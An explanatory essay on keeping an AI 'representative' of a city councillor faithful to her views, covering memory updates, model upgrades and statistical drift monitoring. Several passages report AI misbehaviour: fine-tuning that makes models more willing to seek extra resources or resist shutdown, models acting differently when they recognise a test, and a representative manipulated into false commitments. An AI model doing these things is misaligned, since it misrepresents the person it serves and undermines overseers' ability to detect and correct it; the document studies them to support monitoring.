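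Kang and colleagues conclude that GLM and DeepSeek are interchangeable in this respect, because they differed by only 0.7 points. But the uncertainty interval runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so the gap could be as large as the one between GLM and Gemma. The experiment measured obedience to workplace rules, and nearly all the answers were right. Personal opinions might survive a change of model better or worse.

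The format of the memory also affects how well it survives a change of model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared four formats. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of the results, records with a fixed structure transferred reliably, while accuracy with free-text summaries shifted by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which. However, a fixed structure can hold only what its fields allow. A record reading "rent control: supports" would survive the upgrade, but it would leave out the councillor's condition about older buildings.

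A new model given the old model's complete transcripts can pick up its habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. In the shopping tasks, a larger model given a smaller one's transcripts mentioned checking its work and the budget almost as rarely as the smaller model had. Summarising the transcripts substantially reduced such imitation.

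Choi and colleagues studied working habits, not opinions. If opinions behave similarly, a representative with a store full of old transcripts might seem unchanged just after a base model upgrade, then shift as transcripts from the new model replace the old ones.

### Comparing the models on a frozen memory

Suppose the councillor's view stays the same from January to June, while her representative learns from conversations. In June the vendor replaces the base model. The representative gave her position on rent control in 90% of its answers in January, but in 60% after the replacement. We can't tell from those two figures whether the conversations or the new model caused the fall.

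The operator can find out by running both models on a frozen copy of the January memory and on a copy of the June memory, with saving switched off:

| Answers giving the councillor's position | January memory | June memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 90% | 85% |
| New model | 70% | 60% |

The new model alone accounts for 20 of the 30 lost points, as the first column shows, where the memory is identical. Learning alone accounts for five, as the first row shows. The other five are lost only when the new model uses the June memory, perhaps because it gives more weight than the old model did to a line saved in May. In this example, deleting everything the representative had learned since January would recover only ten of the 30 points.

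The operator should also run the old model on the January memory twice to see how much the result varies by chance. With 100 answers in each cell, a 20-point gap is well beyond chance, but a five-point gap would need about 350 answers per cell to reach twice its standard error.

The frozen copy has to include everything else the model receives, such as the instructions and the search index. If the upgrade also changes how the system searches its memory, the operator can give both models the same passages directly. A second comparison using only the councillor's own statements would show whether old transcripts are hiding a difference between the models.

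An adapter makes it harder to compare the old and new base models. It adds to one particular model's weights, so the operator will normally have to train a new adapter for the replacement. Training it on the same frozen examples keeps new conversations out of the comparison, but the result will still combine the effects of the new model and the new training.

Ideally, the operator does all this before the vendor retires the old model. If the old model is already gone, the operator can still use the answers saved in January and run the new model on both memories, and will lack only the old model's result with the June memory.

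## Deciding what the representative may learn, and from whom

The operator could prevent much of this drift by letting the councillor's representative learn nothing from its conversations. But it would keep telling tenants that she holds advice sessions on Tuesdays after she has moved them to Thursdays, and it would miss a change of mind she mentioned to it herself. A useful update rule lets the representative learn from some of what people say but not the rest, and each way of doing this has a drawback.

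### Facts from anyone, views only from her

A good starting rule is that the representative may learn facts from anyone but may change a view only when the councillor says so. If a tenant mentions that the planning committee now meets on Thursdays, the representative can save that, ideally after checking the council's website. If the tenant argues that rent control reduces building, it can save that he made the argument, but her position stays as it was because only she can settle what she thinks.

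The hard part is separating facts from views. The person's vote against one housing scheme is a public fact, but a model could easily save it as "opposes new housing". Facts can also shift the views the representative expresses. If landlords tell it about every flat that has left the rental market, it may start to describe rent control as harmful, though the person never said so.

"Her word" also needs a narrow definition, because she may argue the opposite case in private to test a speech, and anyone can write a message that claims to come from her. The representative should change a view only when she confirms the new wording from her own account.

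### Proposed changes wait for an answer

To apply this rule, the system has to record who said what. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype in which people's digital twins talk and work in a virtual town. The underlying system, AI YOU, links each summary of past events to the original conversation, periodically compares summaries with the archive, and repairs those that don't match. An operator who copies this has to keep the conversations, including what tenants said about their own lives. Deleting a conversation for privacy also removes the evidence for whatever the system learned from it.

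Consolidation makes it harder to track where information came from, because one line in a summary may draw on ten conversations. The operator can label such a line according to its least reliable source. A sentence based on two of the councillor's statements and one tenant's guess would then count as a guess until the councillor confirms it.

AI YOU also draws general patterns from its summaries and treats them as candidates until enough evidence supports them. Repetition shouldn't count as enough evidence for a representative's views. If forty tenants write that the councillor is softening her position on rent control, the system still has only secondhand claims about her view. It should store such claims separately and keep them from affecting any answers until she accepts or rejects them.

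Reviewing proposed changes takes the councillor's time. Suppose the representative holds 100 conversations a day and one in twenty produces a proposal. That makes 35 proposals a week, which the system might reduce to four questions by grouping them by topic. Wu and colleagues propose a score for personal agents that subtracts a penalty for human oversight from the value the agent delivers. The oversight burden is 1 when supervising the agent is as much work as doing the job without it, and it can go higher. Since owners seldom review much, a proposal about a view should lapse if the councillor doesn't answer.

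### Protected profiles, limits and expiry dates

The operator can put the councillor's most important positions in a short core profile that only she can edit. If the profile is included in every conversation, the representative also doesn't depend on a search to find those positions. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar division between a person's stable values and a store of knowledge and experience. They would also require the agent's model of the person to stay within a fixed distance of the person. An operator can't measure that distance without asking the councillor, so in practice the limit applies to the distance from her last confirmed record. If she changes her mind but doesn't edit the core profile, her old view stays in place.

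A limit on change per week has a similar weakness. Suppose the representative scores her support for rent control from 0 to 100 and may move the score by at most two points a week. One bad day can't move it far, but a persistent audience could move it 50 points in 25 weeks. If she changed her own view from 70 to 30, the representative would need 20 weeks to catch up. The limit should therefore apply to the total distance from her last confirmed position, and her own confirmed changes should be exempt. A limit in points also makes little sense for a position such as "limits only in older buildings", which can't move by two points.

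Expiry dates help with views that lapse without anyone retracting them. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a test of personal agents. For example, someone who is ill may want lighter meals for a while and never say when that changes. The councillor's opposition to parking charges might likewise last only until the new tram line opens. But if the system deletes her view when it expires, the base model's opinion replaces it. It's safer for the representative to say when she held the view and send her a question about it.

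An operator who fine-tunes the model can add a penalty like the one in *CRAFT*, measured against answers that the councillor has checked:

total loss = loss on the new examples + *β* × distance from the reference answers

A large *β* strengthens the penalty, which also hinders corrections she has approved unless the operator first updates the reference answers on those topics. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a more selective loss that would penalise changes made without evidence and reward those supported by it.

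### How AI YOU updates a profile

AI YOU's profile has 22 fields. Five hold demographic facts such as age and occupation, and five hold scores for the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. Six cover attachment anxiety, attachment avoidance, self-efficacy, loneliness, positive mood and negative mood. The other six hold four Myers–Briggs personality scores, communication style and relationship goals. No field holds a political or moral position, so the councillor's view on rent control would have to go into the system's written memory.

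A language model reads the conversation and gives each numerical trait a value and a confidence between 0 and 1, or leaves it blank. It also compares an estimate from the full recent conversation with one from a short extract, and gives less weight to traits with weak support, to limit the effect of a single stray remark.

The system then combines the new value with its existing estimate by a Gaussian update, which averages them according to how certain each is. It treats uncertainty as a variance and sets the variance of a new observation to 1 minus its confidence, with a minimum of 0.001. If the old estimate is *m* with variance *v*, and the observation is *x* with variance *s*, then

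1/*v*<sub>new</sub> = 1/*v* + 1/*s*

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *v*<sub>new</sub>(*m*/*v* + *x*/*s*)

Each value thus gets a weight of one divided by its variance. Suppose a trait stands at 0.70 with variance 0.01, and ten observations of 0.30 arrive with confidence 0.9, so that each has variance 0.1. The old estimate has a weight of 100 and each observation a weight of 10. The result is

(100 × 0.70 + 10 × 10 × 0.30) / (100 + 10 × 10) = 0.50

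| Observations of 0.30 | Estimate | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.0025 |

### The missing speaker

The same formula could track a view, with 0 for firm opposition to rent control and 1 for firm support. But it doesn't account for who supplied the evidence. The estimate ends at 0.50 whether the councillor expressed doubts ten times over a month or one landlord sent ten messages in an afternoon. The formula also counts the landlord's messages as ten independent pieces of evidence.

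AI YOU's profile describes the user, so this would matter only if its estimator also used the representative's conversations with other people. But Lin and colleagues describe a loop in which simulated interactions supply new evidence for the profile. If the system doesn't record who said what, it could count the twin's own guesses as evidence about the person.

The confidence scores add another risk, because a language model assigns them by judging how strongly the text supports a value. An observation with confidence 1 has the minimum variance of 0.001 and therefore a weight of 1,000. A single such observation of 0.30 moves the estimate from 0.70 to 0.34, further than the ten observations above moved it together. If the minimum variance were raised to 0.1, the same observation would move the estimate only to 0.66, as in the table.

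An operator can multiply each observation's weight by a source weight, perhaps 1 for the councillor, 0.05 for anyone else and 0 for the representative's own words. The landlord's ten messages would then move the estimate only to 0.68. But 200 such messages would still move it to 0.50, and a representative as busy as Lennybot could receive that many in two days. A small weight per message only delays the drift, as in the earlier model of an audience's pull. The operator should therefore give other people's messages zero weight when estimating views, and can cap their combined weight when learning facts.

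### Keeping up with a real change

The formula assumes that the true value never changes, so a statement from five years ago counts as much as one from last week. Suppose the system starts at 0.70 with a weight of 100, then records 100 more statements by the councillor at 0.70, each with a weight of 10, for a total weight of 1,100. If she then changes her view to 0.30, ten new statements lower the estimate only to 0.67, and it would take 110 to reach 0.50.

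The usual remedy is to add some variance as time passes, as a Kalman filter does when tracking a moving quantity. If the operator adds 0.001 a week and the councillor doesn't mention the subject for a year, the variance rises from 0.0009 to 0.053. Two new statements of 0.30 are then enough to bring the estimate to 0.49. Without source weights, two messages from a landlord would move the estimate just as far, so the operator needs source weights as well as the added variance.

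Data on how people's preferences change can help in choosing how much variance to add. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. They rated six everyday preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Those ratings moved by an average of 3.64 points.

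That is a move of about 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting only these large moves, each event adds a variance of roughly 0.02 to 0.05, or at least 20 weeks' worth at 0.001 a week. This rough estimate includes people's ordinary inconsistency, and political views may be steadier than everyday tastes. Still, the size of the moves suggests that an operator should add variance after a known event, such as an election or a new job, as well as the small weekly amount.

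Even a well-tuned average can record a view that the person never held, as the estimate of 0.49 does by placing the councillor halfway between her two statements. When she confirms a new view, the system should replace the old one but keep a dated record of it. The formula is better suited to detecting a possible change and prompting the system to ask her about it.

### The refreshed memory anchor

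AI YOU keeps a written summary, called a memory anchor, of a person's identity, speaking style, inferred values, boundaries and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a language model rewrites the anchor using the previous version, the recent conversation and the target traits. The system generates replies from the anchor and recent messages instead of the whole conversation.

Lin and colleagues compared this with a fixed prompt followed by the full conversation. In one test, models played eight fictional roles for 100 turns each, and a language model judged how well they kept to their roles. In the other, seven agents with assigned personalities spent 100 turns accusing and persuading one another in the party game Werewolf, and the researchers measured how far the agents' traits moved from the assigned ones.

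| | Fixed prompt | Refreshed anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity to fictional roles (1 to 5, higher is better) | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| Trait deviation in Werewolf, GPT-4o mini (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.015 |

The anchor clearly helped with the fictional roles. In Werewolf, it reduced deviation for three of the four models, but the deviations were small to begin with. The comparison can't separate the effect of refreshing the anchor from the effect of removing old conversation, which may shift a model's answers, as Geng and colleagues found. The targets also never changed, so the tests rewarded stability and couldn't show whether the system would adapt to a person who changed.

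These tests also provide little evidence about the Gaussian update. Lin and colleagues tested it separately by estimating personality from posts and essays. In one comparison, removing the update raised the average error only from 0.270 to 0.274, though the system's confidence also predicted its accuracy less well. The test treated each text as a single turn of conversation, so it didn't cover evidence accumulating over months.

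Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fictional roles and simulated stress tests can't establish fidelity to real people, and that most of their experiments tested parts of the system separately. For a representative, the anchor adds another risk, because each refresh can add newly expressed beliefs and commitments. If a developer talks the councillor's representative into offering an exemption at turn eight, the refresh at turn ten could save the offer as her commitment.

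### Does resisting drift make a model miss real changes?

Myakala and colleagues tested whether models could follow a user's changes of mind without inventing any. Their benchmark has 2,400 histories of simulated users, each with 10 to 50 sessions, covering health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, new evidence changes the user's belief. Others contain no new evidence and test whether the model nudges the user towards another view.

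They call a change evidence-based revision if new evidence causes it and drift if the model's bias does. Drift in their sense happens in the user, not in a representative. This distinction suits an assistant that shouldn't manipulate anyone, but it would make a poor update rule for a representative. If the councillor drops rent control because she is tired of defending it, her representative has to drop it too, even without new evidence. It also has to keep her current position after a landlord shows it an excellent study, until she has seen the study and decided.

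The benchmark has four measures:

- Belief revision accuracy is 1 minus the model's error divided by the size of the true change. If a belief moves from 0.8 to 0.2 and the model estimates 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83.
- The evidence sensitivity index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moves noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without it.
- The contradiction resolution rate measures how often the model acknowledges and tries to reconcile conflicting statements.
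- The drift coherence score is 1 minus the similarity in direction between the model's change of estimate and the true change, in sessions without new evidence.

These are the results when the models could also see the five most relevant earlier sessions:

| | Revision accuracy | Drift coherence | Evidence sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
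| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The results only partly support the consistent trade-off that Myakala and colleagues see between following real changes and resisting drift. GPT-4o followed real changes well but resisted drift badly, and no model came first on both measures. But the weaker models did badly on both, and across all seven models the two scores rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5.

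The drift coherence score is also hard to interpret. If the user's true belief doesn't change, the formula gives a perfect score however far the model's estimate moves. If the belief changes a little, a model that follows the change loses points, so GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect accurate tracking. The models date from 2024, a language model generated 60% of the histories, and annotators wrote the rest to a schedule. The study provides stronger evidence that models often fail at both tasks than that success at one prevents success at the other.

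An update rule that sets a high threshold for every change blocks real changes in the councillor's views along with false ones. Identifying the speaker eases this trade-off, because the operator can then set a low threshold for the councillor and a high one for everyone else.

### Changes that nobody states

The councillor won't always say when their views change. Li and colleagues tested models on this problem with 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. For example, a user who prefers philosophical discussion might become a chief executive and from then on want direct advice, without ever saying so. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. For many of the changed preferences, one of the wrong replies suited the old preference.

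The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five screening models, some of them also among the 25, all got wrong without the history. The models did favour outdated preferences, choosing them in 29.2% of their errors, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. But most of the difficulty had other causes, since accuracy on changed preferences was only 2.7 points lower than on unchanged ones.

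Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with a keyword search. A message about a new job doesn't mention the preference it alters, so a search for the preference tends to miss the message. When Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

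This is a strong reason to ask the councillor directly. Better inference might also help, since a majority of a three-person panel picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. But the researchers built those cases so that a preference did change, whereas most events in their study of real people didn't produce a comparable shift. If the councillor buys a flat to let, her representative should ask whether her view of rent control has changed, because an inference that she now opposes it could easily be wrong.

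### Using a correct profile

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents act on changing preferences when ordering food, booking travel or choosing shops. Their 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences and add, change or drop them between tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 50% with the full history, 45% when it wrote its own memory and 43% when it searched stored records. The other leading models also did worse with either kind of memory, although some weaker ones improved. Scores generally fell in later tasks as the history grew.

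Even when given the correct preferences, the best family of models averaged only 53%. So even if an update rule keeps the councillor's profile accurate, her representative may not act on it. The tests used everyday preferences in constructed histories and also required using software tools, so the figures don't carry over directly to political views.

The agents were especially poor at noticing when they needed to ask. In one task, a user who drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon orders coffee for a meeting without giving the time, so the agent should ask when the meeting is. Claude models averaged 27% on tasks of this kind, compared with 46% on ordinary personalised tasks. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the representative to decide when to check with the councillor. An expired view, a proposed change or a major event in her life should trigger a question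 automatically.

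## Testing for drift on a schedule

Even a careful update rule lets some errors through, and the councillor never sees most of the conversations. The operator therefore has to test the representative regularly with the probe set and compare its answers with the councillor's.

### Running the test

On the day of the test, the operator copies the live system, including its instructions, profile, memory store, search index and any adapter, and turns off learning in the copy. Each question goes into a new conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) takes a similar precaution in simulated long conversations between AI agents, putting test questions to an agent in a separate call that includes the dialogue so far and keeping its answers out of the dialogue.

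The operator also tests a frozen earlier version, preferably the one the councillor checked before launch, on the same day and on the same server, since the server can affect scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured whether fine-tuning had changed two small models' dispositions, such as how readily they seek extra resources or accept being shut down. An unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between server instances.

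Testing both versions helps to locate the cause of a change:

| Score at launch | Frozen version today | Live version today | Likely source of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | Something the live version has learned |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | Something both versions share, such as the vendor's model, the server or the scoring |
| 80% | 75% | 70% | Both |

The frozen version can change too if it runs on a vendor's model, because vendors sometimes update a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed over two months.

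Repeating the questions shows how much the score moves by chance. Suppose the probe set has 200 questions. The representative always matches the councillor on 124 of them, never on 28, and three times in four on the other 48. Its average score is 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points if the operator asks each question once. About 18 answers will change between two such runs, half for the better and half for the worse, even though the representative is the same. Asking each question five times cuts the standard deviation to 0.7 points.

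Asking two versions each question five times produces 2,000 answers. An operator could run this full test after every round of fine-tuning or change of base model, and a shorter weekly test that asks each question once.

For open questions, a person or another language model has to decide which position each answer takes. The scoring model doesn't have to be especially good. When Kaplan had a model score the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The scoring model contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the tested models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer.

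A scorer's consistent errors also cancel out when it rates both versions. But a scorer that gives the same rating to "rent limits in older buildings" and "rent control" will miss a change from one to the other. The operator should store every reply so that a better scorer can later rate the old and new replies together.

The operator should count unanswered questions separately. Kaplan's fine-tuned reasoning models often reached their output limit before answering. Even the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, while the unmodified model almost never did.

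Each topic needs its own score. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the score for declining extra resources by about 18 points. In a later test with new questions, that fall was 12 points. The largest measured fall is often an overestimate because it is partly due to chance. An operator who finds a sharp fall on one topic should therefore check it with the other version of the probe set.

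### Testing with reasoning on and off

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators often shorten or switch off this step to save time and money. This setting can determine whether a test finds any drift. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then measured how often the model declined options that would expand its own resources or access. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

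| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. A few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly altered the model's direct answers, because the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning restores the influence of the developer's original training.

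The experiment used a small model and deliberately harmful data, but a representative fine-tuned on its own conversations could have the same problem. It might state the councillor's position correctly after reasoning about her profile but give a different one when it answers without reasoning. The operator should test the setting that visitors get and also test with reasoning off, since someone may later turn reasoning off to speed up replies.

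### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is the share of answers that match the councillor's. It ignores how wrong the other answers are. Suppose the operator asks about rent control many times in January and June:

| | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She supports it" (her view) | 70% | 70% |
| "It depends on the area" | 30% | 0% |
| "She opposes it" | 0% | 30% |
| Share of matching answers | 70% | 70% |
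| Average distance from her view, in steps | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The share of matching answers hasn't changed, although the representative now tells three people in ten the opposite of what she thinks. A rating scale captures the change. If "it depends" is one step from her view and "opposes" is two, the average distance has doubled.

Averages can hide changes too. If the representative used to answer 4 every time on a seven-point scale, and now answers 2 half the time and 6 the other half, its average is still 4. Comparing the full distributions of answers avoids this problem. One such measure is the total variation distance:

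*TV* = ½ Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>|

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> are the shares of answer *i* in the two runs. In the table, *TV* is ½(0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the answers have moved. On the seven-point scale, *TV* is 1 because the old and new answers don't overlap.

The total variation distance doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, and small samples inflate it. If an unchanged representative gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 0.16 on average. Comparing two runs of the frozen version shows how large a distance to expect by chance.

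Embedding distance needs no answer categories, so it is convenient for open questions. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar content similar lists. Luo and Laban put three questions to an agent before a conversation and again as it goes on. They ask what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. For each question they calculate

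drift = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*<sub>0</sub>), *E*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>))

*A*<sub>0</sub> is the first answer, *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Luo and Laban assume that rewording an answer barely changes its embedding. For a representative, it is more serious if reversing the answer barely changes it either. Consider these two statements:

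- She supports rent limits in buildings over thirty years old.
- She opposes rent limits in buildings over thirty years old.

Nine of the ten words are the same. If an embedding only counted words, the cosine would be 0.9 and the drift 0.1. "Older blocks need a cap on what landlords can charge" roughly agrees with the first statement but shares no words with it, so its drift would be 1.

Real embedding models capture similarities in meaning between words, but they can make the same kind of mistake. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. In one model, the cosine was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation, so Luo and Laban's formula would give a drift of 0.18 for the paraphrase and 0.06 for the negation. Eight of the nine models gave the negation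 a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them the same cosine.

Cao also tested the models on a large collection of sentence pairs. Even for the pairs people had judged most similar, the models scored a sentence as closer to its own negation than to its partner about 23% of the time. Giving more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation reduced the problem. Cao tested simple negations rather than opposite verbs, and newer models may do better.

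It is also hard to tell from embedding distance whether drift is serious. Luo and Laban tried labelling each earlier message as the agent's own or its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini played both agents, the labels lowered the three drift scores by only 0.024 to 0.042, but human annotators found that the share of conversations in which an agent slipped into its partner's role fell from 82% to zero. An operator can use embedding distance to choose which answers to read first, but a low score doesn't prove that the position is unchanged.

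### Is a five-point fall real?

Suppose the representative matched the councillor on 160 of the 200 questions in January and 150 in June, a fall from 80% to 75%. If the operator treats the runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.042

and *z* is 0.05 / 0.042, or about 1.2. By convention, *z* has to reach about 2 before a difference counts as more than chance.

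But both runs used the same questions, so the operator can compare the answers one by one, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose 16 answers turned from right to wrong and 6 turned from wrong to right. If the representative had not changed, these 22 answers should split about evenly. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, gives

*z* = (16 − 6) / √(16 + 6) = 2.1

The fall is the same, but pairing removes the differences in difficulty between questions. An exact calculation, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about a 5% probability of a split at least this uneven. That justifies another run, but it isn't enough to be confident that the representative has drifted.

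Averaging several answers to each question reduces noise further. In an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

The calculation changes if many of the 200 questions are rewordings of each other. Kaplan wrote each of 30 questions in six ways and found that answers to the different wordings tended to change together. This multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Tripling the variance would lower the *z* of 2.1 to 1.2. The operator should therefore count each group of rewordings as one piece of evidence.

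Scores for single topics are much less precise. With 20 questions and 80% agreement, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.09

or about 9 points. Pairing doesn't help much with so few questions. Even if no answers improved, six of the 20 would have to turn wrong before an exact paired test put the probability below 5%.

An operator can still show that the answer to one question has changed by asking that question many times. If the representative gave the councillor's position on rent control in 18 of 20 attempts in January and 10 of 20 in June, *z* is about 3. This test doesn't measure drift on other housing questions, but a tenant who asks about rent control will get a wrong answer about half the time.

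Testing many topics also produces more false alarms. If the operator tests ten topics separately and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.5% for each topic. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for paired tests and corrections of this kind. In the ranking of nine language models it analyses, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction.

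When a test finds no drift, the operator needs to know how large a drift it could have missed. Kaplan calculates the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 200 questions, asking each one once gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference between two runs. The test would therefore reliably detect only drifts of about 6 points or more, and could easily miss a real five-point fall. Asking each question five times would lower this threshold to about 2.7 points.

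The smallest change a test can detect also depends on how consistent the model is. With 30 questions in six wordings, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. In less consistent models, the limit was between 6.5 and 11 points. Reporting "no drift larger than 6 points" is therefore more accurate than reporting "no drift".

### A cumulative alarm

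Comparing each week's score with the previous week's will miss slow drift, because every step may be smaller than the noise. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control, adds up the shortfalls instead. For a representative with an expected score of 80 and a run-to-run deviation of 1.5 points, the operator could calculate

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 80 − *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.75)

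Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is this week's score, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance of 0.75 points, half the deviation, lets *S* shrink after small random dips. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 6, four times the deviation.

| Week | Score | Shortfall minus the allowance | Cumulative sum | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
| 2 | 78 | 1.25 | 1.50 | no |
| 3 | 76 | 3.25 | 4.75 | no |
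| 4 | 77 | 2.25 | 7.00 | yes |
| 5 | 75 | 4.25 | 11.25 | yes |

A simpler rule raises the alarm when a single score is three standard deviations below the expected score. Here that limit is 80 − 4.5 = 75.5, so the alarm sounds only in week 5. The cumulative sum also counts the poor scores from earlier weeks, none of which was low enough to trigger the simpler rule.

The advantage is greatest for small falls. If the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent from week to week, these are the average waiting times:

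| Lasting fall in the score | Cumulative sum | Three-deviation limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarm) | 336 weeks | 741 weeks |
| 1.5 points | 8 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 3 points | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6 points | 2 weeks | 1 week |

Since the simpler rule catches large, sudden falls slightly sooner, an operator can use both. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but delay real ones.

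These waiting times depend on setting the chart up correctly. If the true average is 79 rather than the expected 80, a false alarm will come after about 16 weeks instead of 336. The operator should therefore average several runs to set the expected score. If each of ten topics has its own chart, one of them would give a false alarm about every 34 weeks, even if all ten are set up correctly.

The deviation of 1.5 points covers only random variation in the answers. The differences Kaplan found between servers were up to twice as large and could trigger the alarm by themselves. To prevent this, the operator can run the frozen version every week and chart the difference between the two scores. That difference has a larger deviation, about 2.1 points, so the allowance and threshold have to rise in proportion.

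The operator also has to reset the chart after any deliberate change, such as a correction to the profile. Otherwise the new score might set off the alarm, or an improvement might hide later drift.

### What a fixed probe set misses

The test can't detect whether the councillor has changed her mind, because it compares the representative with her recorded answers. Someone still has to ask her some of the questions again.

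A probe set also covers only the subjects and situations that someone thought to include. A short question in a new conversation can't show what the representative says after an hour of argument, or to a visitor whose profile it has stored. Geng and colleagues found that stated opinions and actions can drift separately. Some probes should therefore come at the end of a long recorded conversation, some should use a visitor's profile, and some should require the representative to make a decision.

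Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. If the representative endorses a rival in none of 200 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At 100 conversations a day, that rate would produce about ten false endorsements a week. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The operator can search live conversations for known dangers, such as endorsements, instead of waiting for a probe to trigger one.

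The score can also improve without the representative becoming more faithful. If the operator fixes the profile every time a probe fails, the representative will do better on those questions but not necessarily on others. The second version of the probe set can show whether it has improved on other questions too.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test rather than a real user, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the other answers, which suggests that recognition didn't affect the results. But Kaplan didn't test models that deliberately hide drift. As one defence, Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use.

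An operator could take 50 recent questions from the live conversations each month, remove personal details and put them to both the frozen and live versions. If the two versions disagree on eight, the councillor needs to judge only those eight. This covers new subjects and takes little of the councillor's time, though it misses any error that both versions make.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute one. The researcher collects responses that show a trait and responses that don't, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's:

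*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

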